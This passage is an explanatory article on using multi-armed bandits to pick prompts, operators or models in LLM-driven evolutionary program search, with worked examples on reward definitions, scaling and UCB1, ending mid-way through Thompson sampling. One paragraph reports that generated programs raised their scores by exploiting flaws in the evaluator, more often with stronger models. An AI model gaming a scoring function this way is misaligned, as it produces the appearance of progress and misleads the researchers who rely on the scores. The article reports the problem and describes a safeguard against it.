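# Multi-armed bandits for choosing which intervention to test in an automated search loop

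## How the search loop works and what a bandit decides in it

An evolutionary search driven by a language model looks for good solutions to problems that a computer can score. The model writes a program, an evaluator runs it and returns a number, and later programs build on the ones that scored well. Researchers use such loops to look for geometric constructions, faster algorithms and more efficient circuit designs. For each new program, the loop must choose which earlier program to start from, what instruction to give and which model to call. A multi-armed bandit is a procedure for making a repeated choice like this based on the results so far. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose payouts differ and are unknown.

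### One turn of the loop

The best-known loop of this type is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. The *AlphaEvolve* paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the loop's core in six lines of pseudocode. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) splits the same cycle into five stages: choosing parents, building the prompt, calling the model, evaluating and storing.

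A standard test problem shows what happens at each stage. The task is to place 26 circles of any size inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple arrangement, a five-by-five grid of equal circles with the twenty-sixth in a gap, gets fairly close with a sum of about 2.541. The best known packing before AlphaEvolve had a sum of 2.634, and Novikov and colleagues raised this to 2.635. Packomania, a website of packing records, has listed 2.635983 since July 2026. A search can therefore make large gains early on, but later gains are in the third decimal place and beyond.

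A turn starts in the archive, the database of earlier candidates and their scores. The loop draws a parent program for the model to change and a few inspiration programs to serve as examples. Drawing only from the top scorers can trap the search around one early success, so AlphaEvolve and its open-source imitation OpenEvolve keep several separate populations, or islands, and occasionally copy the best programs between them. The archive may also have a size limit. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a database that ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some once it is full.

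The next step is to write the prompt. The blogger alfredclwong (2025) published one for the circle task, which contains a description of the task, the parent and inspiration programs, and an instruction to change the parent. The program must supply a function that returns 26 rows, each giving the two coordinates of a circle's centre and its radius. Novikov and colleagues also include the scores of earlier programs and, where useful, equations or papers about the problem. Many interventions are made in the prompt, since adding one sentence, such as "try a different starting layout", changes what the model is likely to write.

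The model outputs a diff, which lists passages to find in the parent and the text to replace them with. Applying the diff to the parent gives the new candidate. On the circle task, a diff might replace a hand-written grid of centres with a numerical optimiser that moves the centres.

The evaluator then runs the candidate, checks that no circles overlap or stick out of the square, and adds up the radii. This takes little compute, but for harder problems Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single candidate. Ishibashi and colleagues found that some programs raise their scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring function, and that more capable models produced such programs at higher rates, so their system has a second agent inspect each candidate before it enters the archive. Without such a safeguard, a bandit that learns from scores would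 increasingly choose whichever intervention yields the most exploits.

Finally, the loop adds the candidate and its score to the archive, where the candidate can later become a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues say a run usually takes hundreds to thousands of iterations.

### The decisions a bandit can take

In loops of the AlphaEvolve type, as *AgentDiscover* (2026) points out, the model only proposes candidates, and people have designed everything around it in advance. A few newer systems instead let a coding agent read the earlier attempts and decide what to change. A human-designed loop has explicit points of choice, and its designer can hand any of these to a bandit:

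- Which measured property to push: each arm is an instruction to raise or lower an outcome-level factor, meaning a number computed from the candidate's output other than its score, such as how many circles lie against the border (16 in Packomania's record packing).
- Which design idea to add or remove: the arms are idea factors, design choices that a reader could recognise in the code, such as a last step that holds the centres still and enlarges the radii by linear programming.
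- Which operator to apply: mutation, which changes one parent, competes with crossover, which combines two, and with any other rule for turning old candidates into new ones.
- Which language model to call: a small, fast model gives more candidates for the same money, while a large one may give better candidates.
- Which parallel run to continue: several searches, or trajectories, advance side by side, and a trial gives one of them another turn.
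- Which candidate to re-test: where the same program scores differently from one evaluation to the next, the arms are stored candidates, and a trial buys another measurement of one of them instead of a new program.

A property, an idea, an operator or a model is an intervention in the strict sense, because choosing one deliberately changes how the next candidate is produced. Choosing a run or a re-test only changes where effort goes, but the same mathematics applies.

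### The bandit problem

*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) uses the standard definition of a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one arm from a given set and observes a random reward. There are $K$ arms, and the rewards of arm $k$ come from a distribution whose mean $\mu_k$ the agent does not know. At trial $t$ the agent picks an arm $I_t$ and sees only that arm's reward.

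The agent faces a conflict between exploring and exploiting. Suppose that after five trials each, an instruction to polish the parent has averaged 2.61 and an instruction to draw a fresh layout has averaged 2.45. Polishing again exploits what the run has shown so far. But with only five trials, the fresh layouts may have averaged lower by chance. Drawing another one explores. It uses a trial but may correct the estimate. Bandit rules differ mainly in how they divide trials between exploring and exploiting, and in how soon they give up on an arm that has started badly.

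### Total reward, the best arm, or one excellent candidate

The best way to divide the trials depends on the goal of the run. Suppose there are two arms, polishing and fresh layouts, with 100 trials left and a best score so far of 2.620. Polishing always returns a packing that scores 2.620. A fresh layout scores 2.400 95% of the time and 2.635 the other 5%, so its mean score is about 2.412. Assume that the trials are independent and that the reward is the candidate's score, although this is often not the best choice of reward.

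| Use of the 100 trials | Expected total reward | Regret | Chance of reaching 2.635 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on polishing | 262.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 on each | 251.6 | 10.4 | 92% |
| All on fresh layouts | 241.2 | 20.8 | 99% |

The classical aim is a high total reward. Regret measures the shortfall as the expected total from always using the best arm minus the expected total the agent collects, or $n\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\right]$, where $\mu^*$ is the highest mean and $r_t$ is the reward at trial $t$. Each fresh layout adds 0.208 to the regret, so an agent with a good policy soon learns that polishing has the higher mean and then stays with it. This aim suits online advertising, where each poor choice permanently loses money.

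Someone choosing an instruction for next month's runs has a different aim, which is to name the best arm once the trials are over. Simple regret measures the quality of that recommendation as the gap $\mu^* - \mu_J$ between the highest mean and the mean of the arm $J$ that the agent names. Naming polishing gives a simple regret of zero and naming fresh layouts gives 0.208, regardless of the rewards earned during the trials. An even split of the trials is then a sensible plan because it produces evidence about both arms.

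The main goal of a search run is to find one excellent candidate. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop that returns only the highest-scoring response. Nobody uses the others, so a run with ninety-nine bad packings and one that scores 2.635 is better than a run with a hundred packings that score 2.620. In the invented case, this reverses the order of the arms. Polishing earns more total reward and is the arm an agent should name at the end, but it cannot improve the best score so far. A hundred fresh layouts improve it with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99%.

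Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, put this aim into a formula. They judge a policy by the largest reward it has found, and they define its extreme regret as

$$\max_{k}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{t\le n} X_{k,t}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{t\le n} X_{I_t,t}\right],$$

where $X_{k,t}$ is the reward that arm $k$ would give at trial $t$. The left-hand term is the expected maximum from using the most promising arm throughout. Counting only the hundred new candidates, this is about 2.634, from fresh layouts, so constant polishing has an extreme regret of about 0.014. A classical algorithm looks for the arm with the highest mean, whereas an algorithm for extreme bandits should look for the arm with the heaviest tail, as *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) explains. That is the arm whose very high values are the least rare.

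An ordinary bandit can sometimes do this job with modified rewards. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) proves that when every reward below a sufficiently high threshold counts as zero, the arm with the highest mean is also the best arm for finding the maximum. In the invented case, if only scores above 2.620 count, polishing has a mean reward of zero and a fresh layout has a mean reward of 0.132. The proof assumes Pareto distributions, which have no upper limit. Packing scores are limited (the area of the square alone keeps the sum of the radii below 2.88), so the theorem does not strictly apply here, but the idea carries over.

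Average results still matter to a search because an arm that often produces decent candidates adds better parents to the archive. It is also hard to judge an arm by rare successes. Twenty fresh layouts in a row have a 36% chance of containing no success, and after twenty failures the arm looks worthless.

### The fixed schedules that a bandit must beat

A bandit is worth using only if it does better than a schedule fixed before the run. The simplest such schedule is uniform random choice, which gives every arm the same probability at every trial. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) uses this as one baseline for its bandit over language models. Strict rotation, or round robin, uses each arm in turn. Both schedules give the arms equal shares of the trials in the long run, but rotation does so after every full cycle, which is an advantage when trials are few. Xing and colleagues test their allocator of parallel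 runs against both.

Hand-set weights are fixed but unequal probabilities. For example, OpenEvolve's official settings include an exploration ratio of 0.3 and an exploitation ratio of 0.7, and AlphaEvolve can randomly vary the wording of its prompts with probabilities from a configuration file. Hand-set phases change with the trial number, such as fresh layouts for the first half of the run and polishing for the second. There is some basis for such phases, since Novikov and colleagues observed that the search programs AlphaEvolve evolved early on were good at making large gains from simple starting points, while later ones were good at fine-tuning nearly optimal constructions. A designer who expects this pattern can write it into the schedule without any learning.

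These alternatives can be hard to beat. In the invented case, rotation has a 92% chance of reaching 2.635, and choosing the right arm from the start has a 99% chance, so even a perfect bandit could gain only seven percentage points. The room for improvement grows with the number of arms. If there were ten arms and only one could produce the 2.635 packing, rotation would give that arm ten of the hundred trials and succeed about 40% of the time.

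### Where the loop departs from the textbook

Each trial in the search loop changes the archive from which later trials start, whereas the textbook problem assumes that using an arm leaves all the arms unchanged. *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a chain in which the memory of past programs guides the next program, the evaluator scores it, and the result updates the memory. The underlying problem stays the same throughout the run, but the changes to the archive are enough to change an arm's expected reward. Polishing can achieve a lot when a new layout scores 2.60 and has some slack between its circles, but almost nothing once the packing is tight. Its reward then depends on the earlier trial of another arm that produced the layout, and the usual bookkeeping gives that arm no credit for it. Arms whose expected reward changes in this way are non-stationary,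 and some bandit rules allow for them.

There is evidence that the archive matters a great deal. Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with evolution switched off, giving the model the same initial program every time. Results were significantly worse on both problems they tested this way, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one).

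The other departure is the size of the budget. Many of the classical guarantees for bandit rules describe what happens as the number of trials grows without limit, but Chen and colleagues allow each ExpEvolve run 200 evaluated programs, and Xing and colleagues compare search methods at 512 model calls. Some runs are larger, and Xing and colleagues found reports ranging from about 150 model calls to 204,800 candidates in a single run. But evaluation also takes computing time, and in AlphaEvolve the evaluators' total computing time rises in direct proportion to the number of model calls, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

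With 200 trials and ten arms, an even split gives each arm 20 trials. Batching slows learning further. In one configuration, Chen and colleagues divide their 200 programs into 20 generations of 10 and compute each reward by comparison with random candidates from the same generation, so the bandit can revise its choices at most 19 times before the budget runs out. With so few trials, the bandit can easily make the mistake of dropping an arm that succeeds once in 20 trials. A rule cautious enough to avoid this mistake may spend most of the run exploring.

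## Scoring a trial so that the bandit can learn

After each trial, the loop converts the candidate's score into a reward for the arm that produced the candidate. Rewarding improvement on the best score so far fits the aim of finding one excellent candidate, but this reward, $\max(0, y - v)$, is zero for almost every trial. Here $y$ is the candidate's score and $v$ is the best score before the trial. If scores were independent draws from one fixed distribution, the $n$th candidate would set a new record with probability $1/n$. A run of 200 candidates would then set about six records on average, with 0.7 of a record expected from the last 100 candidates.

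Real searches build on their successes and do somewhat better. In one ExpEvolve run of 200 programs, Chen and colleagues counted 11 new bests. The bandit controlled 92 of the programs, spread over seven arms, and its six new bests all came from two arms. If only new bests had earned a reward, the other five arms would have averaged exactly zero, and the bandit could not have distinguished programs that came close to a new best from those that did very badly.

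The nonzero rewards also shrink as the search proceeds. On the circle task, an early change that lifts the best packing from 2.541 to 2.620 gives as much reward as 79 later improvements of 0.001 each, so an arm's average mostly reflects when the bandit tried it. *Toward Comparison-based Adaptive Operator Selection* describes the same problem in adaptive operator selection, an older field in which a learning rule chooses between the mutation and crossover operators of an evolutionary algorithm. Most of the alternative ways to score a trial come from that field, and they differ mainly in the baseline they compare a child with and the unit they measure the difference in.

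### Lowering the bar

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalEvolve*, an earlier system by several of ExpEvolve's developers, keep the best-so-far as the reference point but discount it:

$$R = \max(0,\; y - \tau v), \qquad 0 < \tau < 1.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and positive scores, a child receives some reward if its score is within 5% of the record. They chose this because new records are too rare to estimate their frequency fairly from a few iterations. Near misses are more common, so the averages separate sooner.

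Another option is to compare the child with its parent. Sharma, López-Ibáñez and Kazakov (2020), in *Unified Framework for the Adaptive Operator Selection of Discrete Parameters*, list the baselines in use, which include the parent, the best current parent, the best-so-far and the population's median. They found the gain over the parent to be the most widely used. *ShinkaEvolve* starts from this gain when it rewards language models:

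$$R = \exp\big(\max(y - b,\, 0)\big) - 1,$$

where $b$ is the higher of the parent's score and the score of the program that started the search. The exponential is there to favour models that make bold improvements over models that make safe, minor ones. The system then normalises the result using statistics of the rewards seen so far. Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026), in *MadEvolve*, a similar system for cosmology algorithms, copied the bandit but dropped the exponential, because they found the raw improvement more stable on their fairly smooth problems.

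ExpEvolve uses a control group. Part of each generation consists of random exploration, meaning programs written from randomly chosen examples with no instruction from the bandit. The reward is

$$R = \frac{y - \bar{y}_{\text{rand}}}{\sigma_{\text{rand}}},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over those random candidates. If the whole archive improves, the control group improves with it, so the reward does not drift upwards during the run. The price is precision. With 10 programs per generation, Chen and colleagues have six random candidates to work with, and a standard deviation estimated from six normally distributed scores is typically off by about 30%.

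The simplest reward is the raw fitness score. *Reinforcement Learning for Mutation Operator Selection in Automated Program Repair* (2023) tried this and fitness relative to the parent as the two most basic choices. A reward can also simply record success or failure. The selection rule in *Adaptive Operator Selection Based on Dynamic Thompson Sampling for MOEA/D* (2020) requires a reward of 0 or 1. The algorithm splits a problem with several objectives into many subproblems, and a child succeeds if it beats even one current solution on that solution's subproblem.

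### Rewarding ranks instead of scores

Rank-based credit sorts recent candidates from best to worst and rewards an arm according to its candidates' ranks. In the sum-of-ranks method, a candidate at rank $r$ in a window of $W$ candidates has weight $D^{r}(W - r)$, where $D$ is a decay factor of at most 1. An arm's credit is the sum of its candidates' weights divided by the sum of all the weights. A small $D$ concentrates the credit on the top few ranks.

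*The Road to VEGAS* (Marmion, Dhaenens and colleagues, 2011) describes how the area-under-the-curve method draws a line for each arm. The line starts at the origin and follows the sorted list from the top, moving one step up for each candidate that belongs to the arm and one step right for each that doesn't. The area under the line is the arm's reward. If the arm's candidates come early in the list, the line rises early and the area is large. With two arms and steps of equal length, the area divided by its largest possible value is the probability that a random candidate from one arm outranks a random candidate from the other.

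### A worked example

Suppose the best-so-far is 1.00, the parent scored 0.90, and the random candidates have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The initial program scored less than the parent, and $\tau$ is 0.95. Polishing produced two children, which scored 0.95 and 0.99. Fresh layouts produced three, which scored 1.02, 0.40 and 0, the last because it crashed. All five had the same parent, and every reward uses the best-so-far of 1.00.

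| Reward | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.40 | 0 | Polishing | Fresh layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fitness | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.970 | 0.473 |
| Gain on best-so-far | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| CausalEvolve | 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Gain on parent, losses counted as 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| ShinkaEvolve, before normalising | 0.051 | 0.094 | 0.127 | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.042 |
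| Success (beats parent) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| ExpEvolve | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | −4.5 | −8.5 | 1.20 | −3.77 |
| Sum of ranks, $D = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum of ranks, $D = 0.5$ | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Area under the curve, $D = 1$ | – | – | – | – | – | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Area under the curve, $D = 0.5$ | – | – | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.97 |

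The last two columns show the average over each arm's trials, except in the four rank rows, where they show the arm's share of the credit. In the final row, each step's length equals its decayed weight.

Every definition gives the highest reward to the child that scored 1.02, but which arm scores better depends on the definition. Polishing, which is reliable but has not set a record, scores better under raw fitness, the gain on the parent, ShinkaEvolve's reward and the success count. Fresh layouts score better under the gain on the best-so-far, because of one trial. The two arms nearly tie under CausalEvolve's reward. ShinkaEvolve's exponential makes almost no difference here, because $e^{x} - 1$ is nearly equal to $x$ when $x$ is small. With rank-based credit, the better arm depends on the decay factor $D$, so setting $D$ in effect means choosing between an arm that is reliable and one that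 occasionally produces an excellent child.

The choice between averaging and taking the maximum can matter as much as the formula. *Extreme Value Based Adaptive Operator Selection* (2008) credits each operator with its largest improvement in a recent window, on the grounds that rare, large jumps can be as important as frequent small ones. Fresh layouts score higher by that measure, with a best gain over the parent of 0.12 against 0.09.

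However, an arm's maximum reward tends to rise with the number of trials, which favors the arm the bandit has used most. ExpEvolve therefore corrects each arm's maximum by subtracting the expected maximum of the same number of rewards drawn at random from all the arms. In the example, the expected maximum is 0.32 for two random draws from the five rewards and 1.08 for three. Polishing then scores 1.4 − 0.32 = 1.08 and fresh layouts score 1.7 − 1.08 = 0.62, so the correction reverses their order. Five rewards are far too few to trust this result, but it shows how much of a high maximum can come from more attempts.

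### Changing the scale of the score

Multiplying every score by 100 should not change the bandit's behaviour. Raw fitness, the gains and CausalEvolve's reward all grow by a factor of 100, which keeps the arms in the same order. But many selection rules add a bonus for arms with few trials, and this bonus does not grow with the rewards, so it has much less effect on which arm is chosen. Dividing each reward by the standard deviation of recent rewards prevents this.

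Normalisation does not fully solve the scale problem for ShinkaEvolve's formula, because the formula applies the exponential first. In the example, a gain of 0.12 gets about 2.5 times the reward of a gain of 0.05. If scores are multiplied by 100, the gains become 12 and 5, and the larger one gets about 1,100 times the reward. Dividing the rewards afterwards cannot restore the original ratio. A designer who wants the exponential can avoid this by dividing each gain by a typical gain first.

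Adding a constant to every score should not change the reward either, but it does when the reward uses a percentage of the score. On the circle task with a best-so-far of 2.620, a $\tau$ of 0.95 puts CausalEvolve's threshold at 2.489, so even the simple five-by-five grid, which scores 2.541, would earn a reward. A $\tau$ of 0.999 puts the threshold at 2.617, which separates good packings from ordinary ones. The right $\tau$ depends on how widely the scores of competent solutions are spread, so a value that works on one task may be useless on another.

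ExpEvolve's reward has a similar weakness. To avoid dividing by a tiny number, Chen and colleagues set a floor on the standard deviation, equal to 5% of the absolute value of the random candidates' mean. Suppose those candidates average 2.60 on the circle task with a standard deviation of 0.02. Without the floor, packings that score 2.620 and 2.635 would earn rewards of 1.0 and 1.75. With it, the divisor is 0.13 and they earn 0.15 and 0.27. The floor therefore removes most of the difference between rewards late in the run, when good packings have similar scores.

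Ranks avoid most of this. According to Sharma and colleagues, multiplying the objective by a positive number doesn't change rank-based credit, and Marmion and colleagues note that such credit also makes the bandit less sensitive to the size of its exploration bonus. Ranking improvements over the parent protects against linear changes of scale, but taking the logarithm of every score can still reorder the improvements. Ranking the scores themselves protects against any transformation that keeps their order. In *Toward Comparison-based Adaptive Operator Selection*, ranking improvements gave very good results on a standard test problem and some artificial scenarios, while ranking only the scores gave results that were no better than reasonable. Ranks discard the size of a success, so a record broken by 0.001 and one broken by 0.1 both take first place.

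### Objectives that are negative or minimised

CausalEvolve's formula fails when scores are negative. If the best score so far is −3.00 and $\tau$ is 0.95, the threshold is −2.85, which is higher than the best score. A child that scores −2.95 would then be the best candidate of the run but get no reward. *ShinkaEvolve*, for example, has a language-model training task whose score is the negative of the sum of two losses.

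Minimised objectives lead to the same problem, because the usual way to handle them is to flip the sign. Four of ExpEvolve's 11 mathematical tasks are minimised. One is to find a low upper bound on a constant, and Chen and colleagues report only values above 1.50 for it. If the best value is 1.51, the flipped record is −1.51 and the threshold is about −1.43. A program would have to lower the bound to 1.43 to earn any reward, so the bandit would probably receive only zero rewards for the rest of the run.

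Subtracting a margin is safer, as in $\max(0,\, y - (v - \delta))$. The margin $\delta$ is in the units of the score and could be, for example, half the standard deviation of recent valid scores. In the worked example, $\delta = 0.05$ gives exactly the same rewards as $\tau = 0.95$, and the formula still works when the scores are negative or have a constant added to them. Rewards based on differences, such as ShinkaEvolve's, need only the change of sign, as does ExpEvolve's reward. Ranks need only the opposite sorting order.

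Other ratios need checking too. One measure in the survey by Sharma and colleagues, written for minimising cost, multiplies a child's gain over its parent by the best cost so far divided by the child's cost. This gives more weight to children close to the best cost when costs are positive, but to children far from it when costs are negative.

### Candidates that fail to run

A crash has no natural score, so the designer has to assign one. Zero is a common choice, but it is a serious mistake on a task where all scores are negative, because it ranks a crash above every working program.

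Even when scores are positive, giving a failed program zero has drawbacks. Rewards that cut off at zero treat a crash and a mediocre program alike, so an arm that always crashes looks no worse than one that always falls just short. Raw fitness separates the two. ExpEvolve's formula separates them so strongly that, if the bandit averages its rewards, one crash in the example cancels out five children that each scored 1.02. ExpEvolve gives failed programs a score below the worst successful one, and because it values arms by their maximum, a crash does little damage to an arm that has also done well. A designer who prefers averages can put a lower limit on the reward, such as −2. If the reward is a rank, failures go to the bottom of the list.

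A further option is to reward validity separately. *EPOCH* (2026), a system that evolves heuristics and scores them on many problem instances, gives an operator the reward

$$R = 0.6\,g + 0.25\,\nu_p + 0.15\,\nu_v.$$

Here $g$ is the fraction of instances on which any of the operator's new children beats the best result so far, $\nu_p$ is the fraction of valid children that beat the best parent on average, and $\nu_v$ is the fraction of children that are valid. An operator gets a small reward for working code and a much larger one for progress. Counting records separately for each instance also makes them less rare, because there are many to break. With only one instance, as on the circle task, $g$ again depends on the rare event that caused the original problem. If each arm's children in the example came from a single draw, polishing would score 0.40 and fresh layouts would score 0.825,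 with almost three quarters of the latter coming from the one record.

Some trials fail for reasons unrelated to the arm. In ExpEvolve, a language model call that fails because of a rate limit produces a failed program and uses up part of the budget. It would be better to leave such a trial out of the arm's record. But leaving out all failures would be wrong, because an arm that crashes nine times out of ten would then be scored only on its one success.

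### Arms that receive weak parents

Suppose two arms each add 0.05 to their parent's score, but the first happens to draw a parent at 0.90 and the second a parent at 0.70. Their children score 0.95 and 0.75. Raw fitness is higher for the first arm, and so is ExpEvolve's reward, which is +1.0 for the first and −1.0 for the second. CausalEvolve's reward is zero for both here, but in general it is also higher for the arm with the better parent. Only comparing each child with its parent shows that the two arms are equally good.

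Comparing with the parent has the opposite bias when an arm ignores the parent it is given. An arm that writes a new program scoring 0.85 every time gains nothing on a parent at 0.90 and 0.15 on a parent at 0.70. ShinkaEvolve limits this bias by never letting the baseline fall below the initial program's score, so a model can't earn credit by repairing a very poor parent. A more general solution is to draw the parent at random before the bandit chooses the arm. Differences in the parents each arm receives then even out over many trials, although much of the difference remains with 20 trials per arm.

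Programs in ExpEvolve have no single parent, but the examples used to write them raise a similar issue. Programs written under the bandit's instructions draw on the best program in the archive and other strong ones, while the control group draws on successful programs picked at random. Part of the reward therefore reflects better examples rather than the instruction. Every arm has this advantage, so it should mostly cancel out when the bandit compares arms, but a positive reward does not prove that an instruction helps.

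Another choice is whether to credit an arm when its children later succeed. *Reinforcement Learning for Mutation Operator Selection in Automated Program Repair* rewards only the operator that directly produced the child. Sharma and colleagues also give no credit to earlier operators, citing a study in which doing so sometimes made results worse.

### Charging an arm for its cost

So far every trial has counted equally, whatever it cost. The natural correction is to divide an arm's total reward by its total cost. In the worked example, fresh layouts score slightly higher than polishes under CausalEvolve's reward, at 0.023 against 0.020 per trial. If a fresh layout costs one and a half times as much as a polish, its reward per unit of cost falls to about 0.016, below the polish's 0.020.

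Dividing the reward by cost suits a search for one excellent candidate when the reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. An arm that succeeds with a small probability $p$ at a cost of $c$ per trial produces about $pB/c$ successes from a budget $B$, so the arm with the highest $p/c$ has the best chance of producing at least one. Division does not work when rewards can be negative. A reward of −4.5 divided by a cost of 5 becomes −0.9, so an expensive failure scores higher than a cheap one. With ExpEvolve's reward, subtracting a charge proportional to the cost is better, although someone then has to decide how much reward a dollar or a minute is worth.

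The cost used in the score should cover the whole trial, including both the model call and the evaluation. If one model costs 1 cent per candidate and another costs 5 cents, but each evaluation costs a dollar, the trials cost $1.01 and $1.05, so the model's price hardly matters. If the search is limited to a fixed number of evaluations, there is no reason to count the model's price unless money is also short.

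Existing systems account for time and money more loosely. *Extreme Compass and Dynamic Multi-Armed Bandits for Adaptive Operator Selection* builds on a method that scores operators by their execution time, their gains in fitness and their effect on the population's diversity. Li and colleagues give each language model a weight that reflects its cost or capability, and they multiply the model's whole selection score by it, including the bonus for having had few trials. A low weight therefore makes the bandit explore an expensive model less, so it may take longer to discover that the model is worth its price. If a selection score is negative, as can happen when most children score below their parents, a weight of one half moves it closer to zero and makes the bandit more likely to choose the expensive model. Setting negative gains to zero before averaging prevents this.

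## Rules for choosing the next intervention

Most bandit rules need only the number of trials $n_k$ and the average reward $\hat\mu_k$ for each arm $k$. To compare the rules, suppose the arms are three instructions with true mean rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the run lasts 200 trials. Uniform random choice gives an average reward of 0.5 per trial, 0.1 less than the best arm, so its regret over the run is 20.

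### Exploring on a timetable

Explore-then-commit tries every arm $N$ times, compares the averages and uses the arm with the highest one for the rest of the run. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that if $N$ is proportional to $(n/K)^{2/3}(\ln n)^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the length of the run and $K$ the number of arms, regret grows no faster than $n^{2/3}(K\ln n)^{1/3}$, up to a constant. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a run of 200 trials would give 29 trials to each of three arms, or 87 in total. With ten arms, each would get 13, and exploration would take 130 of the 200 trials. The guarantee assumes that an arm's rewards are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If another arm becomes better after the commitment, the rule does not switch to it.

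Epsilon-greedy spreads exploration over the whole run. At each trial it picks a random arm with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise the arm with the highest average so far. *Online Learning* (2018) notes that a constant $\varepsilon$ makes regret grow in proportion to the number of trials, because the rule keeps picking poor arms at the same rate. This matters little in a short run. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, random exploration adds 0.01 to the regret per trial in the example, or 2 over the whole run. The greater risk is that the arm with the highest average so far is not the best one.

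The standard remedy is to shrink $\varepsilon$ as $K/(d^2t)$, where $t$ is the trial number and $d$ is smaller than the gap between the best two arms. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of $n$. But here $d$ must be below 0.1, so the formula gives a probability above 1 until trial 300, and the search would choose at random throughout the run. The designer must also know the gap in advance, and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports that performance worsens quickly when $d$ is a poor estimate of the gap.

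### UCB1 and the size of its bonus

UCB1 (UCB stands for upper confidence bound) tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}},$$

where $t$ is the number of trials so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent rewards between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true mean. An arm can therefore win a trial because it has done well or because it has had few trials. If it turns out to be poor, its bonus shrinks and the rule moves on.

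Suppose that after 20 trials the three arms have had 10, 6 and 4 trials and their averages equal their true means.

| Trials | Average | Bonus | Total | Total with a tenth of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.774 | 1.374 | 0.677 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.499 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.224 | 1.624 | 0.522 |

UCB1 picks the arm with the lowest average next because the bonuses differ by up to 0.45, while the averages differ by at most 0.2. Multiplying the bonuses by 0.1 reverses the order, so the rule picks the arm with the highest average instead. The choice switches when the multiplier is about 0.44.

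If the averages stayed at these values for 200 trials, the full bonus would give the arms about 102, 59 and 39 trials, not very far from an even split. A tenth of the bonus would give them about 190, 7 and 3. Over millions of trials, the bonuses of the better arms become tiny whatever the multiplier, but over 200 trials the multiplier largely determines how the rule behaves. Practical systems therefore make the multiplier adjustable. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which evolves game strategies with a language model and uses UCB to pick parents, multiplies the bonus by an exploration coefficient $c$. *An Experimental Study of Adaptive Control for Evolutionary Algorithms* (di Tollo, Lardeux and colleagues, 2014) describes a scaling factor with the same role in operator selection.

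The multiplier can be chosen from the width of the range that an arm's rewards can cover, because Hoeffding's inequality depends on that width. UCB1 assumes a width of 1. If each arm's rewards stay within a range of width 0.1, a multiplier of 0.1 is correct and the guarantee still holds. Success-or-failure rewards always have a width of 1, so the guarantee does not cover a multiplier of 0.1 for them. The sharpest proofs covered in *Regret Analysis* need a multiplier above 0.5, and at that level the worst arm in the table still gets the next trial.

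The guarantee itself says little about short runs. For UCB1 it limits expected regret to

$$\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\left(\frac{8\ln n}{\Delta_k}+2\right),$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the best mean and the mean of arm $k$. For the three arms and 200 trials the limit is about 640, although random choice has a regret of only 20. The limit falls below the regret of random choice after about 11,000 trials. UCB1 usually does much better than its limit, but in a run of 200 trials the theorem cannot show that it beats a fixed schedule.

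A better rule would not fully solve the problem. For rewards of 0 or 1, any rule that does well on every such problem must in the long run try the 0.5 arm about $49\ln n$ times. At $n = 200$ that is about 260 trials, more than the whole run. The formula holds only in the limit, but it suggests that 200 trials are too few to reliably tell a success rate of 0.5 from one of 0.6. Expected regret is also an average over many runs, and a single run can do much worse. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* notes that UCB has a small but not negligible chance of regret proportional to the length of the run.

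### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, represents uncertainty as a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward. At every trial it draws one plausible mean for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. For rewards of 0 or 1, the usual model is a Beta distribution:

1. Start with no successes and no failures for each arm.
2. Draw $\theta_k$ from $\text{Beta}(S_k+1,\,F_k+1)$, where $S_k$ and $F_k$ are the arm's successes and failures.
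3. Use the arm with the largest $\theta_k$.
4. Add 1 to that arm's successes or failures.

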